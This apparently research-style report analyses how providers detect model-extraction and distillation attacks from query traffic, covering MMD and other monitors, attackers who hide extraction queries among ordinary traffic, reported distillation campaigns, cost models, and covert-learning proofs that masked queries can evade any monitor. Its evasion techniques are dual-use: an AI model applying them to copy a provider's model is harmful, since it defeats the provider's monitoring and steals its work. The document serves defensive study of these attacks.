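For each pair, 80% of the honest queries were used to set up the monitor and the other 20% to measure false alarms. Each window held 1,500 queries, and its score was the average squared MMD between the window and 20 random batches of honest queries. The threshold was the 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between honest batches.

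The monitor flagged only 0.3% of honest windows, or about six of 2,100, although its 95th-percentile rule might be expected to flag about 5%. The threshold comes from single comparisons, while an incoming window's score averages 20 comparisons and so varies less. When Liu and colleagues scored each window against only one honest batch, the false positive rate was 5.3%. The standard version therefore applies a stricter test for flagging windows than its rule implies, and it misses some heavily diluted attacks as a result.

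They compared it with six other methods, all adapted to use the same kind of windows and thresholds from honest traffic alone:

| Method | Honest windows flagged | 5% attack share | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
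| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Pseudo-energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 86.0% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

Three of these methods score each query separately and average the results. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query lies from the average honest one, allowing for the directions in which honest queries vary most. Pseudo-energy uses the query's distances to clusters of honest queries, and DATE uses a language model trained to detect words that don't belong. SEAT counts pairs of unusually similar queries. CAP was originally a defence that alters the model's answers, but only its measure of how widely the queries spread is used here.

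Mahalanobis distance caught more attacks than MMD at a 5% share, but it also flagged one honest window in seven. On the medical queries, its false positive rate averaged 33.3% over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1 points, which means it flagged every honest window in one run and none in the other two. Its detection rate at a 5% share had the same average and standard deviation, so its alarms on the medical queries probably depended more on which honest queries went into the reference set than on the attack.

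### PRADA and SEAT on text

Liu and colleagues also ran the older monitors with their original scoring rules, and the alarms were almost no help in telling attackers from honest customers. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest query streams and 49.0% of attacking ones. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest accounts and 15.0% of attacking ones.

SEAT had worked well on images, where it reportedly had false positive rates below 0.05% and forced attackers who adapted to it to use 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. It looks for pairs of similar queries because an image attacker often sends several altered versions of the same picture. An attacker who sends thousands of different sentences leaves no such pairs.

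In some of the text tests, the attacker's queries seem to have been less alike than the honest ones. When the adapted SEAT raised an alarm only for too many similar pairs of queries, it caught 64.3% of undiluted attack windows. That is nine fourteenths, so it probably caught every window in nine of the 14 pairs tested and none in the other five. When Liu and colleagues had it also raise an alarm for too few similar pairs, detection of undiluted attacks rose to 100%, but the false positive rate rose from 7.0% to 13.0%.

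A score that can be either abnormally high or abnormally low may look normal at some mixture of ordinary and attack queries. When the attacker sent Wikipedia sentences to a film-review classifier, the adapted PRADA detected 68.7% of windows at a 25% attack share, none at 50% and all at 100%. Doubling the attack share from 25% to 50% would therefore have made the attacker harder to detect. MMD has no such gap, because the traffic's distance from a clean reference set always grows with the attack share.

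### Real sentences instead of random words

The BERT-API tests show how much ordinary-looking text helps the attacker, because they compare both random words and real Wikipedia sentences with the same honest queries.

| Honest queries | Random words, 5% share | Wikipedia sentences, 5% share | Wikipedia sentences, 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 88.0% | 52.7% | 100% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 65.3% | 11.3% | 100% |
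| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 86.0% | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 90.7% | 4.0% | 51.3% |

When attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, using real sentences cut the average detection rate from 82.5% to 18.0%, although the attacker knew nothing about the monitor. The effect was largest for SQuAD and BoolQ, probably because both datasets are themselves built from Wikipedia articles. The monitor still detected the attack in every window once the attack share reached 25%.

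Even a 4% detection rate would eventually expose a long attack by a single account. If windows are independent, the attacker would set off an alarm about once every 25 windows, after collecting about 1,875 useful answers. No honest window in the SQuAD and BoolQ tests set off an alarm.

Honest traffic in these tests is narrower than it usually is. In 13 of the 14 pairs, all the honest queries come from one dataset, such as film reviews or news stories. Wikipedia sentences stand out in such traffic, but they would be much less unusual among requests to a general-purpose assistant. Only the medical pair used real chatbot conversations, and its honest and attack queries were both about medicine. The monitor detected 46.7% of that pair's windows when attack queries had a 5% share, with a standard deviation of 37 points between runs, and all of them at 10%.

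Detection of heavily diluted attacks also depends on the encoder. Across five encoders, the detection rate at a 5% share ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%, while the false positive rate stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%. Queries chosen to resemble ordinary traffic under one encoder might therefore be detected with another, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Queries chosen to evade MMD

Liu and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker on one task, copying a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker used MeaeQ with one of two new methods for choosing queries. The "regularized" version penalised choices that raised the MMD score, and the "projection" version chose queries closer to the region that the monitor accepts as honest.

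| Choice of queries | Detected at 5% share | Detected at 10% share or more | Copy's accuracy | Agreement with victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MeaeQ | 84.0% | 100% | 76.38% | 78.33% |
| Regularized | 70.0% | 100% | 67.43% | 70.07% |
| Projection | 78.0% | 100% | 67.09% | 70.87% |

Neither disguise helped at a 10% share or above. Both made the copy about nine percentage points less accurate. Guessing between the two labels would be right about 50% of the time. The copy made without a disguise beat guessing by 26 points and the copies made with one beat it by about 17, so each disguise removed roughly a third of the copy's advantage over guessing.

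The lower detection rates at a 5% share are weak evidence that the disguises worked. If each rate comes from the study's usual 50 windows, the monitor caught 42 windows of the original attack, 35 of the regularized version and 39 of the projection version. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance. In the main results, the original attack's detection rate averaged 94.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Rates of 84%, 100% and 100% would give those figures, so the adaptive test probably started from the run in which the monitor did worst. If so, repeating the original attack with a different random seed changed detection by 16 points, more than either disguise did.

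The loss of accuracy is more surprising, because image attackers who used data closer to the victim's domain generally got better copies as well as a better disguise. This attacker probably lost accuracy because it was still choosing from Wikipedia text, which contains few sentences that read like film reviews. Choosing sentences that resembled reviews left less freedom to choose those most useful for training the copy. An attacker with unlabelled film reviews could send those instead and might avoid this trade-off.

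Liu and colleagues call their adaptive test representative rather than exhaustive, since it covers one task and two variants. They say a stronger attacker could search a larger pool of queries, paraphrase or restyle them, or match the embeddings of honest traffic more closely while keeping the queries useful for training. They therefore present the monitor as a baseline, not a complete defence against an attacker who knows everything about it.

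### Extraction with real users' prompts

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same group, included an attack that needed no disguise. It compared two ways of choosing 1,000 queries. SeqKD draws them from a fixed pool, which is 80% real prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and 20% questions from eleven public datasets. QEDKS expands three seed questions into 498 queries from templates and 499 follow-up questions.

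| Monitor | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

The MMD monitor missed all 20 SeqKD batches, even though every query in them was part of the extraction. This is the clearest case of a language-model attack passing as ordinary use, and the attacker didn't have to adapt to the monitor. SeqKD's ordinary-looking queries didn't consistently produce worse copies than QEDKS's queries. With a Llama model as the victim, the SeqKD copy averaged 61.1% accuracy on six tasks and the QEDKS copy 59.1%. With a Qwen model, the averages were 57.6% for SeqKD and 63.3% for QEDKS.

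The detection test used batches of only 50 queries and measured false alarms on only four honest batches. A monitor that flagged half of all honest batches would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of flagging none of the four.

Longer windows might also have caught SeqKD. If the honest prompts came from similar chatbot conversations, four fifths of the attacker's queries resembled honest traffic, and only the questions from public datasets, about ten in each batch, would have shifted the distribution. Detection depends roughly on the share of unusual queries times the square root of the window length. This product is 1.4 for these batches and would be 7.7 for windows of 1,500 queries. In the earlier window-length tests, a value of 3.9 was enough to detect 93.6% of windows. The attacker could leave out the public datasets, but would then lose many of the mathematical and scientific questions.

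### Disguised traffic in laboratories' reports

AI companies have reported real distillation campaigns in which some traffic looked like ordinary use, but their reports include little about how often monitors detect such traffic. In February 2026, Anthropic described a proxy service that resold access to its Claude models and ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The service mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder. This is the cover-query strategy at commercial scale, with the advantage that the service's customers supply the cover queries and presumably pay for them.

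Anthropic doesn't say what share of that traffic was distillation, or what share of the distillation its monitors detected. It says the prompts in the campaigns it found differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, but a list of detected campaigns can't show how many better-disguised ones went unnoticed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns whose queries came from real users. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi replayed saved conversations and coding sessions from its own models in more than 400,000 requests. Anthropic presents this as a way of collecting training data, not as a disguise, but a monitor that checked only the content of the queries would have seen real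 users' requests.

The number of accounts would also have made it hard to monitor each one separately. Moonshot used 5,380 accounts, which sent an average of about 56 requests each in the ten days. At that rate, one account would take about nine months to fill a 1,500-query window.

Some of these companies wanted more than Claude's usual answers, and their requests looked less like ordinary traffic as a result. In the largest campaign Anthropic had measured, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. A monitor can look for a repeated instruction like this even when the rest of the request is natural. Anthropic says it uses classifiers to detect extraction, and account metadata that can reveal proxy services. The report gives the number of exchanges in each campaign, but no detection rates for either method.

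Attackers can disguise metadata too. In a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warn that some distillation requests pass through third-party services that automatically obscure who the user is. They also say the companies spread their work over several providers to avoid detection at any single point.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers obtained by around 90% to 99%. This isn't a detection rate. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the reduction to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning, which could reduce the data obtained even if Anthropic recognised no more of the attackers' queries than before. A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic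 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, gives a false positive rate below 0.1%, but doesn't say whether that counts requests or accounts, or how much distillation the system catches at that rate.

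## What does the attacker give up in accuracy and money?

If an attacker needs K useful queries, each query costs p and the query multiplier is M, the attack costs pKM. An attacker who can spend freely can pay for the extra queries that the disguise requires. An attacker with a fixed budget B gets only B/(pM) useful queries, so the copy is less accurate. Disguises without cover queries have a multiplier of 1 but can still make the copy worse. In the film-review test, choosing ordinary-looking text lowered the copy's score by about nine percentage points.

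### A fixed budget of 100,000 queries

Pal and colleagues trained copies on different numbers of answers, and their results give a rough idea of how much accuracy an attacker loses by using some queries as cover. The table shows the accuracy of copies trained on answers to random web photographs. It assumes a limit of 100,000 queries, where every query not used for training is cover.

| Classifier | 10,000 useful queries (multiplier 10) | 15,000 (6.67) | 25,000 (4) | 100,000 (1) |
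|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 65.06% | 72.89% | 72.07% | 79.64% |
| House numbers | 65.30% | 74.34% | 74.32% | 81.93% |
| Traffic signs | 53.02% | 63.48% | 68.44% | 85.69% |

If 15% of the queries belonged to the attack, the attacker would lose about 7 percentage points on clothing, 8 on house numbers and 22 on traffic signs. These figures are illustrative, because Pal and colleagues ran the attacks without cover queries. The smaller losses are also uncertain. On clothing, the copy trained on 30,000 answers scored 69.67%, less than the copy trained on 15,000, so chance can move these figures by a few points.

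The 15% column is realistic for traffic signs, where VarDetect missed the attack at that share. On clothing, the attack escaped detection only at 5%, which would leave 5,000 useful queries. None of these tests used so few, and the copy trained on 10,000 was already 15 points worse than the one trained on 100,000.

Learning curves for classifiers often follow a power law, with the copy's error rate roughly proportional to K^(−β). With a fixed budget, a multiplier of M then multiplies the error rate by M^β. The accuracies at 15,000 and 100,000 queries give a β of about 0.15 on clothing and 0.49 on traffic signs. A multiplier of 6.67 therefore raises the error rate by a third on clothing and by a factor of two and a half on traffic signs, so cover reduces the copy's accuracy most where the curve is still steep. Two points are too few to confirm the power law, but a provider could measure the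 curve for its own model by training copies on query sets of several sizes.

An attacker who wants to fool the victim gives up much less. Pal and colleagues also altered images until the copy misclassified them and counted how often they fooled the victim too. On clothing, this success rate was 79.94% with 15,000 queries and 78.74% with 100,000. On traffic signs it was 85.76% and 94.56%. (The main text of the paper gives accuracies of up to 93.96% for copies made with web photographs, but those numbers match the success rates for fooling the victim and look like a copying error.)

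All these losses are small compared with what an attacker loses by being caught. When VarDetect blocked the attackers who sent random web photographs, their copies reached 9.96% accuracy on clothing, 15.42% on house numbers and 7.40% on traffic signs. An attacker who expects to be blocked would therefore accept a high multiplier to avoid it.

A provider can also make each answer less useful to the attacker. In the CIFAR-10 example, returning only the winning label instead of the probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy by 13 points, more than a multiplier of 6.67 does on clothing or house numbers. *StolenLoRA* (2025), which uses synthetic images to copy classifiers adapted from public networks, reports that the same change lowered accuracy on bird species from 75.35% to 67.00% when the copy and the victim started from the same public network. When they started from different networks, the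 effect was inconsistent, and returning only labels sometimes produced a better copy.

### Cover queries that also train the copy

The fixed-budget example counts every cover query as wasted, although new images from the victim's domain also help to train the copy.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurate a copy an attacker can make with in-domain data alone. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 data, the copy reached 79.21% accuracy, and with 50% it reached 92.09%, compared with 95.54% for the victim. The attacker in the HODA tests needed 50,000 CIFAR-100 photographs to reach 79.86%. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in all, so 10% is at most 6,000, and the HODA attacker needed at least eight times as many images for about the same accuracy. This ratio is only approximate because the two studies trained different networks.

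Suppose one new in-domain image teaches the copy as much as v off-domain queries, and the attacker holds H such images. An undisguised attacker with N queries would send all H images and use the remaining N − H queries for off-domain photographs. A disguised attacker sends ρN off-domain photographs and fills the rest of the budget with the H images, repeated as often as necessary. If repeats teach nothing, the disguise divides the total training value by

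$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{vH+N-H}{vH+\rho N}$$

This effective multiplier is close to 1/ρ when H is small and falls to 1 when every cover query is a new image. For 100,000 queries at an attack share of 15%, with v = 8:

| In-domain images held | Times each is sent | Effective multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85 | 4.7 |
| 5,000 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 20,000 | about 4 | 1.4 |
| 85,000 | 1 | 1.0 |

The formula adds up the value of the answers, although in practice each additional image improves the copied model less than the one before. Even so, it shows that the nominal multiplier of 6.67 can greatly overstate the cost to an attacker who has a few thousand suitable images.

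The disguise in the last row adds no cost but is nearly pointless, because an attacker with 85,000 in-domain images could send only those and have no off-domain photographs to hide. Shafran and colleagues found that adding off-domain queries to in-domain ones improved the copy only slightly. Cover queries are therefore most useful to an attacker with few ordinary images, for whom the effective multiplier is still high.

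Whether new cover queries help also depends on what the attacker wants to copy. Ordinary chat prompts, which were useless to Khilar's simulated attackers, would be good training data for copying a chatbot's general behaviour.

### What an attacker with good data still gains

Shafran and colleagues use these results to question the usual claim that model extraction saves the attacker the cost of collecting data as well as the cost of labelling it. In their experiments, access to in-domain data mattered more than other factors, such as how the attacker chose the queries. An attacker who needs such data must collect the images first, and the victim model then only supplies their labels.

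*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an attack on a narrow classifier that labelled pathology images with 85.72% accuracy. The attacker sent it general photographs and a different kind of medical image, and the resulting copy was at most about 40% accurate.

But labels can be most of what an attacker needs. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) had already treated it as natural to assume that the attacker has unlabelled data, because someone who steals a model for their own use has inputs they want to run through it. Training is also cheap once the labels exist. In September 2026, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Canvas pricing* listed an estimated charge of $5.19 for training a custom image model on 50,000 images. Human labels for those images would cost at least $600 at the prices below. An attacker who doesn't have to pay for human labels therefore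 avoids nearly all the remaining cost of a small classifier.

Image generators have since weakened the other half of the argument, that in-domain data is hard to get. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes an attacker who trains the copy on generated images. With 5,000 queries and the victim's probabilities, the copy reached 88.8% on CIFAR-10, against 93.9% for the victim. Earlier attacks without real data stayed below 14% with the same number of queries. If a monitor accepts such images as ordinary, the attacker has an unlimited supply of images that both disguise the attack and train the copy.

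In the same tests, a copy of a ten-class bird classifier reached 83.6% accuracy after 30 queries, compared with 92.4% for the victim. A network can't learn much about birds from 30 answers, so most of the copy's ability probably came from the generator. This fits Shafran and colleagues' view that data matters more than queries. A monitor like VarDetect, which waits for 100 queries, would never have tested the account.

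### When a multiplier of 4 to 10 deters

An attacker has little reason to extract a model if getting the answers another way costs less. Most published multipliers are between about 2.5 and 11, and they can be converted to dollars using current prices.

In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists image labelling by API at $0.001 per image for the first million images in a month, with lower rates after that. For human labels, AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* lists what customers could pay Mechanical Turk workers in May 2026, starting at $0.012 per image. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI* recommends using several reviewers to improve accuracy. Its July 2026 example pays three reviewers $0.012 each, plus a service fee of $0.03 per item for the first 100,000 items. The table shows the cost of 50,000 useful answers at these prices, if all the queries fall in one month.

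| Source of 50,000 answers | Cost |
|---|---|
| API, no cover | $50 |
| API, multiplier of 4 | $200 |
| API, multiplier of 10 | $500 |
| One human worker per image | $600 |
| API, multiplier of 39 | about $1,750 |
| Three human workers per image | $1,800 |
| Three human workers plus the service fee | $3,300 |
| API, multiplier of 422 | about $13,900 |

At a multiplier of 10, extraction still costs less than the cheapest human labels. In the earlier worked example, the multiplier is 39 for a monitor that judges each 1,500-query window separately and 422 for one that averages the scores of all the windows. If that example is roughly right, a provider that keeps a running average can make extraction more expensive than human labelling without raising its prices.

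The table treats one answer from the victim as equal to one human label. That is fair for in-domain images, but an attacker with plenty of those needs no cover. An attacker with off-domain photographs needs more answers for the same result. If v of them teach as much as one labelled in-domain image, extraction is cheaper only as long as

$$M<\frac{L+d}{v\,p}$$

where L is the price of a label and d the cost of obtaining an in-domain image. With v = 8, p = $0.001 and free in-domain images, the break-even multiplier is 1.5 for the cheapest human labels and 4.5 for three workers per image. It rises to about 8 with the service fee. A multiplier of 4 to 10 is therefore enough to make extraction a poor choice for many attackers who could easily collect suitable images. If those images are private or rare, d can be large, and the multiplier may not deter them. Shafran and colleagues also use a cost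 model to find the price per label at which extraction breaks even.

General-purpose models have made independent labels much cheaper for some tasks. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) describes a project in which GPT-4o, a commercial language model, labelled radiology reports for $0.0024 each. Labelling 2,000 reports and training a local model on them cost about $6. For text classification, *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) projected that running 170,623 texts through three commercial models would cost $147.59 at February 2026 prices, or about $0.0003 per answer. Where a general model labels well enough, a specialised API that charges $0.001 per query stops being cheaper once the multiplier reaches 2.4, or sooner if the general model's labels cost less than $0.0024.

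The radiology project was a small distillation that made no attempt to disguise its queries, so we can use it to estimate how disguise would change the cost of copying one skill. The project's local model would pay for itself over three years if the hospital processed about 900 reports a year. If disguising the queries multiplied the cost of querying by 10, the initial cost would rise to about $50 and the break-even point to about 7,400 reports a year, or 20 a day. That could deter a small clinic but probably not a large hospital.

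The same logic applies to anyone who copies a model to avoid paying for it. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) estimates that running an image detector on one's own hardware costs nearly 3,000 times less per image than using an API, excluding upkeep. The copy saves almost the full price of every query it replaces, so the attack pays for itself once the copy has processed about as many images as the attacker sent to the victim. If the attack needs 10 times as many queries, that number rises from 50,000 to 500,000, whatever the API charges, which deters attackers who would make little use of the copy.

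Queries to large language models cost more. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in September 2026, 20% less than its predecessor. Tokens are the word fragments that such models read and write. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gave median prices of $2 and $10 for comparable models. With Opus 5.5, 50,000 exchanges of 500 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens each cost $1,600 in total. A multiplier of 4 raises this to $6,400, and a multiplier of 10 raises it to $16,000. At the median prices, these costs halve.

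People would charge far more for the same work. Even at $0.96 each, one of the higher amounts on the Mechanical Turk list, 50,000 written answers would cost $48,000, and few experts would write a detailed solution for $0.96. A tenfold increase in cost might discourage a student or a small company, but it is a minor expense for a company that trains large models. A reseller avoids this expense if its other customers supply and pay for the cover queries.

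The multiplier also overstates the cost if cover exchanges are shorter than useful ones. If each cover exchange had only 100 input and 100 output tokens, a multiplier of 10 would raise the cost with Opus 5.5 from $1,600 to about $2,700, not $16,000. A provider can make this saving harder to achieve by comparing both the length of an account's answers and the content of its queries with ordinary traffic.

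## Is there a limit to what any monitor of queries can catch?

If an attacker's queries follow exactly the same distribution as honest ones, no test on the queries alone can separate the two. Better statistics, more memory and more computing power don't change this. For an account with N queries, every monitor satisfies

$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false positive rate}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}\big(P_a^{N},P_b^{N}\big)$$

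where the two distributions are those of a whole attacking record and a whole honest one. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. If the distance is 0.05 and the provider accepts a 1% false positive rate, no monitor can catch more than 6% of attacking accounts. An attacker who dilutes extraction queries has to work slowly to keep this distance small, which is the square-root trade-off. With identical distributions, the distance is zero however many queries the attacker sends. In the neighbouring problem of attackers who search for inputs that fool a model, Hooda et al., in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, also derive upper bounds on the detection rates of stateful monitors.

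The attacker's gain then depends on how much ordinary queries reveal, and sometimes they reveal everything. Suppose the victim adds one private layer to a public network that turns each input x into d features φ(x), and returns exact probabilities. For any two classes i and j,

$$\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_j(x)}=(w_i-w_j)\cdot\varphi(x)+(b_i-b_j)$$

Each answer gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, where d is the number of features, so an attacker can copy the model exactly with d + 1 ordinary inputs if their features are independent. With 2,048 features, that takes 2,049 queries. An honest customer who kept the answers would have the same information.

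### Random examples and chosen queries

Learning theory distinguishes between learners who receive labelled inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution and learners who can choose any input and ask for its label. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats extraction as learning from chosen queries.

Choosing inputs carefully can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. For example, if a classifier splits the numbers between 0 and 1 at an unknown threshold, an attacker can locate the threshold to within 1/1000 in 10 queries by halving the interval each time. Random inputs would take roughly a thousand. A monitor that forced the attacker to use random inputs would make this attack about 100 times longer, but wouldn't prevent it.

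Parity functions show a much larger gap. The input x and the model's secret k are both strings of n bits. The correct answer, ⟨k, x⟩, is 0 if the bits of x in the positions where k has a 1 add up to an even number, and 1 if they add up to an odd number. Suppose each answer is independently wrong with probability μ. An attacker who can choose queries sends uᵢ, the string whose only 1 is in position i. The correct answer is then the secret bit kᵢ, so the attacker can recover it by repeating the query a few times and taking the majority answer.

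With random examples, the attacker has to combine answers until the unwanted bits cancel, and every answer brings its own chance of error. The sum of t noisy answers is correct with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2\mu)^t$$

With one answer in eight wrong and 50 answers in the sum, that is 50.00003%. Recovering k from such examples is the Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) problem. The LPN assumption is that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem or, equivalently, tell the noisy answers from random bits. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

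A monitor could protect a model that is this hard to learn from ordinary inputs. The provider would only have to reject accounts whose queries differ from those of honest users, without recognising every method of extraction. An attacker who passed that test would be left with examples from which the model is too hard to learn.

### Chosen queries that look random

*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) showed that an attacker can choose useful queries that no efficient observer can tell from random ones. Its main example is a biologist who has to run experiments in a public laboratory without revealing their purpose, but the paper also applies the idea to monitors of model extraction.

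A covert learning algorithm has to produce a good copy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy h must satisfy

$$L(h)\le\alpha\,L(H)+\varepsilon$$

Here L(h) is the copy's error rate and α is a constant. L(H) is the lowest error rate of any model in H, the class of models the attacker considers. If the victim belongs to H, L(H) is zero and the copy's error rate is at most ε.

The algorithm must also be private. An efficient simulator, given only random examples from the victim and no knowledge of H, must be able to produce a record of queries and answers that no efficient test can distinguish from the real one. The definition lets the observer choose the victim model, which matters because a provider knows its own model. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) separates hiding the learner's strategy from hiding what is learned, and only the strategy matters to a monitor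 of extraction.

The simplest construction copies a noisy parity function. The secret k has about √n ones, and each answer is wrong with probability 1/√n. The attacker first sends n random queries x₁, …, xₙ, records the answers y₁, …, yₙ, and arranges the queries as the columns of a matrix X. The attacker then draws two more strings, s and e, in which each bit is 1 with probability 1/√n, and hides the useful query uᵢ inside

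$$\hat q = Xs\oplus e\oplus u_i$$

The symbol ⊕ means adding bit by bit and keeping only whether each sum is odd or even. The monitor receives X and q̂ but not s or e. Distinguishing Xs ⊕ e from a random string is the LPN problem again, with s as the secret, so q̂ also looks random under the assumption. Giving the monitor k doesn't help, because the attacker can prepare every query before receiving any answer.

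The attacker does know s, and can use it to remove most of the mask. Adding ⟨y, s⟩ to the answer for q̂ gives

$$k_i\;\oplus\;\langle k,e\rangle\;\oplus\;\langle \eta,s\rangle\;\oplus\;\eta_0$$

where η marks which of the first n answers were wrong, and η₀ is 1 if the answer to q̂ was wrong. The strings k and e have about √n ones each, so on average they overlap in one position, and the overlap is even about 57% of the time. The same is true of η and s. For large n, the result equals kᵢ about 50.9% of the time. Canetti and Karchmer prove that it exceeds 50.1%, which is enough for a majority vote over many fresh masks.

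These queries are not truly random. With n = 1,000 and X given, typical masks come from only about 2⁴⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so an observer with unlimited computing power could easily distinguish them from truly random strings. This attacker's protection therefore comes entirely from the difficulty of the LPN problem, not from the total variation bound.

### Does the LPN assumption still hold?

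The best general attack on LPN is by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003). It is designed to cancel unwanted bits while adding as few noisy equations as possible. The attack divides the n positions into blocks, groups the equations that match on the last block, and adds pairs within each group so that the block becomes zero, then repeats this for the next block. Each round doubles the number of equations in a sum, so after ½ log₂ n rounds each sum contains only about √n of them.

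For 1,000 bits with one answer in eight wrong, a sum of 32 equations still has a bias of about one in 10,000, which an attacker could measure. But each block is 200 bits long, so the attack needs more than 2²⁰⁰ equations for most of them to have a match in each round. In general, the time and the number of equations needed are both 2^O(n/log n). In 2005, Lyubashevsky reduced the number of equations to slightly more than n, but the time rose to 2^O(n/log log n).

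In *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) wrote in September that these two results were still the state of the art after more than 20 years. Their new algorithms match those running times on the related task of proving that no secret fits a set of random answers well, but they do not solve LPN faster. In *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise*, Shiu (2026) explores quantum attacks but doesn't claim that they will compete with existing methods.

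Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a research version of Claude found a quantum attack on encryption standards built on structured lattices. The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, and a panel of cryptographers found no new attack by conventional computers. Structured lattices are a different problem from LPN, so the LPN assumption still stands in December 2026, as far as published work shows.

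The hardness of LPN is still an assumption, however. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call the assumption foundational in cryptography, but say it is a central open question whether typical LPN problems are as hard as the worst cases of some other hard problem. Researchers have shown such a link for a similar assumption, Learning With Errors.

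Canetti and Karchmer's result for decision trees needs a stronger, subexponential form of the assumption: that solving LPN takes longer than 2^(c√n) for every constant c. The known attacks are consistent with this, since their running time has an exponent of about n/log n, which grows much faster than √n. For a million bits, n/log n is about 50,000 and √n is 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

### Karchmer's theorem

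In 2023, Karchmer used covert learning to prove a limit on monitors that judge clients by the distribution of their queries. Such a monitor is complete if it lets benign clients use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from copying the model.

The theorem covers models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and polynomial size means the tree grows no faster than a fixed power of n. If the subexponential LPN assumption holds, no efficient monitor for these models can be sound and also satisfy a basic form of completeness.

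The argument is short once a covert attack exists. A complete monitor must usually accept a client who sends random honest queries. If it usually rejected the covert attacker, it would itself be an efficient test that told the attacker's queries from honest ones, and privacy rules that out. Its two acceptance rates can therefore differ only by an amount that shrinks faster than 1 over any power of n:

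$$\big|\Pr[\text{accepts attacker}]-\Pr[\text{accepts honest client}]\big|\le\mathrm{negl}(n)$$

The attacker receives the answers and builds the copy, so the monitor isn't sound. The attacker can do this without knowing which monitor the provider uses or adapting to its alarms.

The covert attack on trees is the difficult part. A small decision tree agrees more often than chance with a few parity functions, each of a few input bits. Canetti and Karchmer's attacker uses masked queries to find these parities, then combines them into a copy. They state that the copy's error is at most four times the best possible error, plus ε, so it is at most ε if the victim is itself a small tree.

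But the September 2021 version of their proof seems to have a gap. To remove each mask, the printed algorithm multiplies the answer by (−1)^⟨s,r⟩, where r is a uniformly random string. The algorithm never uses an all-zero s, so this factor is equally likely to be +1 or −1, which destroys the signal. The small bias that a lemma gives the factor comes only from the all-zero s. Allowing an all-zero s wouldn't fix the problem, because those queries would be sent with almost no mask. The noisy-parity construction is not affected.

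Karchmer's theorem appears to build on the tree result, so its proof needs a different way to remove the masks. In 2025, Anand, Karchmer and colleagues still cited covert learning as a route to undetectable model stealing, without mentioning a gap.

### What the theorem leaves open

The tree result assumes that honest customers' inputs are uniformly random bit strings, but real customers send photographs and sentences. A masked query to an image classifier would look like random noise, which VarDetect detected easily. Karchmer extended the method to product distributions, in which each input bit is independent but may favour 0 or 1. The extension covers only functions that depend on about log n of the n input bits. Neighbouring pixels and words are far from independent, so the extension doesn't apply to ordinary images or text either.

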